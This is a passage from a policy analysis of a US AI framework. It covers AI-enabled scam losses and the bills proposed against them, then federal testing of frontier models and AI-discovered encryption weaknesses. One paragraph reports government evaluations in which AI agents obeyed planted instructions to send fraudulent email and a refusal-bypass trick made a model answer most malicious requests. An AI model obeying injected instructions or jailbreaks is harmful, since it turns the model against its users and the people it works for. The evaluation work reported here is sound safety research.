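| Reported losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Losses of people aged 60 and over | $7.7 billion | $352 million |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
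| Losses to fake business emails and similar scams | $3.0 billion | $30 million |

AI-related complaints therefore account for about 4% of reported losses. The first column includes other cybercrimes, but $17.7 billion of it was fraud. The FBI has no comparable AI figures for earlier years, so it's impossible to tell from this report how fast the problem is growing.

The framework's concern for seniors is reasonable. People aged 60 and over who reported an AI-related crime lost an average of about $112,000, nearly three times the average for all complaints from that age group. But people who were younger or didn't give their age reported about 60% of AI-related losses, so a law that protected only seniors would leave out most of those losses.

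Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to distress scams, such as fake family emergency calls. That is less than 1% of what they lost to investment scams involving AI, so even if Congress banned all voice cloning, most AI-related losses would remain.

In the FTC's separate count, people reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, about 25% more than in 2024 (FTC, 2026). Imposter scams, with or without AI, accounted for $3.5 billion. Some of the costliest start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. The FTC's and FBI's totals shouldn't be added together because they overlap. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

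Actual losses from AI-related scams are probably much higher than the $893 million reported, because victims often don't notice a good fake. The FBI points to the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realize AI was involved, though some of that gap must be ordinary fraud. A few complaints may also mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program.

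Many victims never report online scams and crimes. The Consumer Federation of America estimated their true cost in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Because both figures are about seven times the FBI's, the estimate seems to correct for victims who don't report, but not for those who report a scam without realizing that AI was involved.

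### What federal agencies can already do

Federal prosecutors can charge almost any online or telephone scam as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a bank. Another law adds up to 10 years for telemarketing and email fraud aimed at people over 55. Neither law depends on whether the scammer used AI.

The FTC's 2024 Impersonation Rule lets it sue people who pose as a business or government agency and ask a federal court for refunds and civil penalties, though it can't send anyone to prison. By June 2026, the FTC had brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone. Most of the defendants are named companies that a court can order to pay, such as American Tax Service and MediaAlpha. Anonymous scammers overseas, such as those in Cambodia, would probably ignore a lawsuit.

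The rule also doesn't cover someone who pretends to be a relative. The scammer who cloned the granddaughter's voice has committed wire fraud, but the FTC could use this rule only if it showed that the gang also posed as a business or an agency.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the robocall law, so callers generally need a person's consent before using them. A month earlier, New Hampshire voters had received robocalls in a clone of President Biden's voice. The FCC later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Scammers won't ask for consent, but the FCC can find American callers and phone companies, so the ruling is more useful against them.

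### Why scammers get away with it

The biggest cryptocurrency investment scams mostly come from organized crime groups in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to run them. American police can't raid a scam compound in Burma, but they can sometimes persuade another government to act. Joint operations with India led to about 175 arrests in 2025. One raid near Delhi shut down a call center network that had cost more than 600 Americans $48.7 million, but call center scams as a whole cost victims over $2.9 billion that year.

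Another problem is how quickly victims pay. Nearly two thirds send money within 24 hours, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money, and in 2025 banks froze $679 million at its request, or 58% of what scammers had tried to take in those cases. But the team handled only 3,900 cases in a year with more than a million complaints. For people aged 60 and over, banks froze $33 million, about 0.4% of their reported losses.

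A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025, an older Missouri resident who was buying a property sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI's team had it frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The bank holding the account already knew it was suspicious, so the city's bank could recall the money.

Freezing stolen money is much less effective with cryptocurrency, because no bank can reverse a transfer between wallets. About 74% of AI-related losses in the FBI's figures involved cryptocurrency. Investigators can still trace the money and ask an exchange to hold it, but this takes training, software and time.

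Most police departments are short of all three. Online scams are typically too small for a federal investigation, and local police aren't equipped to investigate them, according to *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* (Reddick, 2026). The scam that took $9,000 from the man in Ohio could easily go uninvestigated.

More investigators could do work like the FBI's Operation Level Up, in which agents look for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam and warn them. In 2025, they reached 3,780 victims, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed, and saved them an estimated $226 million. Nobody can know exactly how much those people would have sent, but even half the estimate would exceed everything the FTC has recovered under its Impersonation Rule.

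### The March 2026 executive order

President Trump ordered a broader effort against scams two weeks before the framework appeared. Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about foreign criminal groups and doesn't mention AI.

The order gave several cabinet departments until early July to write a plan that identifies the groups behind scam centers and proposes ways to dismantle them. The plan also has to create a unit to coordinate the federal response. Prosecutors must keep prioritizing online fraud, and the State Department must press foreign governments to act. Countries that tolerate scam centers could face sanctions, visa restrictions or cuts in aid.

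The Attorney General had until early June to recommend a program that would return seized money to victims. Such a program could help people whose money the FBI recovers years later, when it's no longer clear which money came from which victim.

The order fits the problem fairly well, since it deals with foreign groups and coordination. But it depends on money Congress has already approved, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the plan, so outsiders can't easily check whether the departments met their deadlines. If Congress wants to strengthen "existing law enforcement efforts", as the framework asks, it could start by funding the order's work and requiring public progress reports.

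### What the bills would add

The main bills differ a lot in what they would change.

| Bill | Main change | Type of change | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Higher maximum penalties for fraud that uses AI, and a crime of impersonating federal officials with AI | Penalties and a new offense | Introduced in November 2025 |
| AI Scam Prevention Act | Ban on using AI to impersonate a person, business or official in order to defraud | New FTC powers | In a Senate committee since December 2025 |
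| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Crime of digital impersonation with intent to defraud, and a working group on detection | New offense and coordination | Introduced in early 2026 |
| QUIET Act | Disclosure of AI in robocalls, and higher penalties for AI impersonation | Disclosure and penalties | Introduced |
| GUARD Act | Permission for police to use existing federal grants on financial fraud | Money | Passed the House on September 15, 2026 |
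| SCAM Act | Duty for online platforms to verify advertisers and screen for fraudulent ads | Duties on companies | Introduced |

On August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed every bill in the table except the GUARD Act as only introduced. The GUARD Act in the tracker is an unrelated bill about children and chatbots. Any bill in the table that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse.

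The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud to between $1 million and $2 million and set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years when the offender used AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025). The prison terms would hardly change, because wire fraud already carries up to 20 years and bank fraud up to 30. Courts can also already fine an offender twice the victims' losses, which in a large fraud may exceed the new limits.

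Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant used AI to get the higher penalty. That could be difficult for a phone call that nobody recorded, so they might well charge ordinary wire fraud instead.

The AI Fraud Accountability Act has a similar weakness. Its new crime carries up to three years in prison, according to PolicyRisk, far less than the maximum for wire fraud. The bill's working group could be more useful, because it would develop ways for banks and phone companies to detect and trace fakes.

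The AI Scam Prevention Act would fill a gap by covering AI impersonation of individuals as well as businesses and officials, so the FTC could act against someone who cloned a granddaughter's voice. It would also prohibit "substantial assistance" to such fraud, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025). This ban could apply to an American company that knowingly supplies scammers with voices or phone numbers, even if the scammers are abroad.

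The GUARD Act is probably the most practical of these bills. Reddick reports that police could use grants to hire fraud analysts, buy software that traces cryptocurrency, and name a contact for banks that spot a scam. For the man in Ohio, this could mean that a detective takes his case and knows which bank to call. However, R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* (2025) points out that the bill adds no federal spending. A department that uses grant money for a fraud analyst will have less of it for other things.

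AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, supports the GUARD Act and also wants Congress to pass the STOP Scams Against Seniors Act, which would help police hire and train investigators. In *Lawmakers* (2026), a form letter to members of Congress, AARP describes state and local police as overwhelmed by the number and complexity of scams. It also asks Congress to stop taxing victims on stolen retirement savings. Currently, someone tricked into emptying a retirement account can owe income tax on the stolen money.

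### Penalties or duties on companies?

Another view is that Congress should focus less on prison sentences and more on regulating the companies that scammers need. A scammer abroad who expects never to be caught has little reason to care whether the maximum sentence is 20 years or 30. But the scam still has to go through a phone company or an online platform, and usually a bank, all of which Congress can regulate.

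Banks have the clearest chance to stop a scam payment but little financial reason to do so. American law generally makes a bank refund a transfer that its customer didn't authorize, but if a scammer tricks the customer into sending the money, the customer usually bears the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into making a fast bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to check more carefully who opens its accounts.

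Banks reply that guaranteed refunds could make customers careless and attract false claims. Customers would also face more delays on legitimate payments, and banks would pass on some of the cost. These are fair objections to unlimited refunds, but a cap and an exception for gross carelessness would address much of the problem. Refunds wouldn't cover cryptocurrency a victim already owns, but many victims buy it with money from a bank account, so the bank often has one chance to question the payment.

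The House took a smaller step on June 25, when it voted 414 to 2 for a bill by Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Wagner’s bipartisan bill to protect Americans against financial fraud* (2026). The bill would allow but not require mutual funds to delay a withdrawal when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older customer.

The FTC told Congress that people report losing more money to scammers who reach them through social media than through any other channel, according to PYMNTS's summary of the testimony. The SCAM Act would require platforms to verify advertisers' identities and take reasonable steps against fraudulent ads. It's hard to argue that a company paid to show an ad for a fake investment should have no duty to check it. But the bill covers only paid ads, so it wouldn't stop a scammer who starts with a friendly private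 message.

Another bill, the NO FAKES Act, would require platforms to remove unauthorized AI copies of real people. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill could help the surgeon who told the July hearing that a deepfake video of him was promoting a fake product. It would not address phone calls that use a cloned voice, because no platform hosts them.

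In 2025, Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and easily cloned a voice from public recordings with four of them. Companies that make these products could require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before copying their voice. Scammers could switch to free software that they run on their own computers, but those with little technical skill would find this harder.

The framework would largely leave Congress to decide what stronger federal action involves. It would spare state laws against fraud, but the White House wants to stop states from penalizing AI developers when other people use their models illegally. Ohio, for example, could prosecute a scammer who used AI to copy a granddaughter's voice, if it could find him, but it couldn't fine the company whose software he used.

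## Can national-security agencies judge the risks of the most capable AI models?

National-security agencies can probably judge the risks of hacking and code-breaking, as long as AI companies let them test new models and tell them about dangerous discoveries. There is little recent public evidence on whether they can judge other dangers, such as help with chemical weapons, because the government's main AI testing center has stopped publishing its results. In 2026, companies warned the government that their models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. The government took the warning seriously but dealt with the companies mostly in secret, and it's unclear whether the companies had any legal duty to do what it asked.

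### Testing a model and blocking it

An agency with the technical capacity the framework asks for could test a model, warn the president and suggest changes to the developer, but it couldn't stop the developer from releasing the model. That would take a law requiring approval before release, similar to the one that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuse to license a reactor.

The framework does not propose such a law. In the section on innovation, the White House says that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards". Taken literally, this would still let Congress give an existing agency the power to block a model, but the administration clearly did not intend that.

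### What a good test requires

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model could break into the control system of a water utility. Its staff build a copy of such a system, give the model ordinary hacking tools and let it try many times. They then compare its results with those of older models and skilled people.

If the model succeeds, the agency knows it can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in early December the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. An agency that tested the same models with little computing power might have found nothing and wrongly concluded that they were harmless.

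The testers also need the model before its release, ideally in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. If the model refuses, they can't tell whether it has the knowledge to comply. This matters because someone who stole the model could probably train it to stop refusing.

Some tests also require secret knowledge. If a model describes how to build a nuclear weapon, only someone who knows the real design can tell whether the description would work, and that person can't publish the correct answer. A company can hire excellent hackers and biologists to test its models, but it needs the government's help to test what they know about nuclear weapons.

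### Who does this work?

Three parts of the government have most of the relevant expertise.

| | Commerce Department's AI center | National Security Agency | Energy Department's laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive action in 2023 | Defense Department intelligence agency, with new AI duties under a June 2026 order | Federal law on nuclear secrets, plus a June 2026 presidential memorandum |
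| Resources | $10 million a year | Secret budget, tens of thousands of people at its headquarters | Nuclear weapons scientists and some of the world's fastest supercomputers |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary access before release | Joint projects with companies |
| Public results | Stopped publishing evaluations in 2026 | Security advice, but its AI tests are classified | Few, because most weapons work is secret |

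The Commerce center is the only one of them whose main job is to evaluate AI. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. More recently, it changed the name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers to call AI "super intelligence."

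The center's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies Britain spends around $80 million a year. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overhead, the center's budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired and fired one within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and NIST's head is now acting director.

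The center can't force a company to hand over a model. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after public release. But they didn't require anyone to publish the results, and not every frontier company signed one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The center used to publish some detailed evaluations. In September 2025, it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. In one test, AI agents doing ordinary tasks came across planted instructions to do something harmful, such as send a fraudulent email. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents running American models. In another test, when evaluators used a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly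 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. All of these models were already public, so the center could use the results to warn users but not to prevent a dangerous release.

By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing such reports. The center still helps develop tests. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of questions meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops its own AI models, owns a large share of Scale, so the government should check the questions itself before relying on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also launched a separate testing program in July, which will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data.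 Exclusive data makes a test more reliable because developers can't train their models on the answers.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is much larger. It collects foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That's probably right for cyberattacks, but the Energy Department's laboratories know more about nuclear weapons.

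The laboratories have already helped at least one company. In 2025, Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency developed a filter meant to distinguish dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power. It was right 96% of the time in early tests. This kind of cooperation suits both sides because it combines the government's secret information with the company's access to users.

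### What the president has added since March

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the main federal response so far to the problem the framework describes. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. It directed several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

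A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order also says that this section does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for new models.

An earlier draft would have gone further. It was said to give the government 90 days of access, according to TechTarget. Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

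Thirty days is probably enough to run tests the NSA has already prepared. It may be too short to discover a new kind of attack, especially if the agency has to learn how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at designing a biological virus could fall below the threshold, and so could one whose main danger was its use in scams.

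The agencies finished the voluntary testing rules in August, but the White House had not released them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who saw them could train a model to fail them. It's harder to see why the public can't know who takes part or what happens if a model does badly.

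Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on using AI for national security. It tells the NSA, the Energy Department and others to work with companies to protect data centers and advanced AI. This work could include joint tests. In October, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

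The order provides no new money for this work and relies on funds that Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the new center it is supposed to run for sharing information about software flaws. The framework asks Congress to ensure that agencies have enough technical capacity, and a larger budget would be an obvious first step.

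Congress has done less than the president. The annual defense law that Trump signed in December 2025, three months before the framework, required the Pentagon to create a team to assess the AI models it uses. That should help the military avoid buying unreliable models, but it doesn't cover the models companies release to everyone else. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 House bill, would require evaluations of certain models before their release. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 discussion draft, outlines security tests for frontier models.

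### The encryption warnings

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve. RSA, one of the most common systems, relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. A much faster way to find them could let an attacker read private messages or impersonate a bank's website.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had promptly told the government. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers.

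VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the issue privately since the summer. Google was also involved, but less so. The companies told the NSA and the Commerce center that their models were progressing much faster than expected.

On December 2, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. After consulting the companies, the offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

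These messages may be consistent. A foreign government can record encrypted military traffic now and decode it in ten years, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet is already a problem for information that must stay secret that long. Most people's card payments don't need such lasting protection.

Neither the government nor the companies named the weak systems. The security expert Soghoian (2026) collected others' clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack a common type of elliptic-curve encryption with ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him something similar. This is informed speculation, and people responsible for hospital or bank networks had little other information.

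### Did the companies pause their research?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request, but they haven't confirmed it. The New York Times reported the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3. Three days later, two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google had also paused (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei agrees that the administration asked for a pause but found it unclear whether every company complied.

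In their joint statement of December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and added safeguards to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause and defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities before release, saying it gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

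Both accounts could be true, because a company could stop looking for new attacks and still test its models before release. But the statement reads as if the companies oppose a long pause and don't want to criticize the NSA openly.

Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering tougher rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get a "first look" at important findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would be a serious problem for companies with many foreign researchers, some of whom might lose access to their own work.

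Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research. That is a reasonable argument for limiting who can see it, but stopping the research is harder to justify. Soghoian told Reuters that no government can "maintain a monopoly over math". One source told the news agency that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, and Chinese companies kept working, the pause erased about two thirds of the American lead.

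OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was more sympathetic to the NSA. He said on a podcast that encryption is a special case because the government has a strong interest in it, and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

### What this says about voluntary consultation

The voluntary system passed its first important test, because the companies reported what they had found and the government issued a warning before any known attack. But this was a relatively easy case because AI companies depend on the same encryption as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace theirs by mid-2027, years earlier than they previously intended. A company would have much less reason to report that its new model was too dangerous to sell.

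Outsiders also can't check how promptly the companies acted, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The government's assessment of the threat is just as hard to verify, because it drew on the companies' advice and, as Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know the details had to promise secrecy.

"Voluntary" may also be the wrong word for the NSA's request. A company that sells to the government, or hopes to, can't easily refuse its largest intelligence agency. TechTarget makes a similar point about the June order, warning that federal contractors may face an unofficial requirement to take part.

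The administration seems to have gone beyond requests in some cases. VandeHei reports that it has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not explain which law allowed this. If these accounts are right, the government already blocks some models, although the administration did not request that power in the framework and disclaimed it in the June order.

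That arrangement is worse than an open rule in at least one respect. If the government rejected a model under a published law, the company would know the standard and could challenge the decision in court. A company that gives in to private pressure has neither protection, and the public may never learn that there was a problem.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a developer shouldn't get to decide whether anyone checks its most dangerous product. Careless companies are also the most likely to skip a voluntary test. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, criticized the June order because companies could still release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also notes that a major developer could decline to take part,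 the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short.

Others think expertise and cooperation are enough, at least for now. BGR considers the voluntary system "a workable starting point", and VandeHei describes the handling of the encryption problem as smart and proactive. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the June order, though formally voluntary, creates a substantial system for testing models before release. Engineers may also speak more freely to an agency that can't punish their employer. A test written into law could be out of date within a year, although Congress could avoid that by letting an agency update it.

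Compulsory testing would also create a security risk. If every developer had to give the government its unreleased models and the details of their weaknesses, the government would become a single, very attractive target for foreign spies. The voluntary system already creates some of this risk.

Another worry is that the testers will end up serving the companies. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the Commerce center's staff had recently started reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the new arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. OpenAI has asked for the center to get more of both. A company with good safety practices might welcome a competent tester, so the request doesn't prove that the industry controls the center. But an agency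 that depends on companies for access, advice and political support will find it hard to criticize them.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American networks but can use undisclosed weaknesses in encryption to break into foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses and argues that the government's process for deciding what to disclose favors secrecy. He would rather have NIST speak for the government. NIST would need to disclose much more to do that, since its only statement on the matter by December 7 named no algorithms.

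The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't take money from AI developers. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies.

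Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing but let the companies decide whether to release them, an option between the current system and full licensing. It could also require the Commerce center to publish a summary of each test, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would stay close to the framework because it needs no new rulemaking body and gives nobody a veto. A company could still release a model that had failed, but its customers, insurers and investors would know about the failure. The center would need much more than $10 million a year to run these tests properly.
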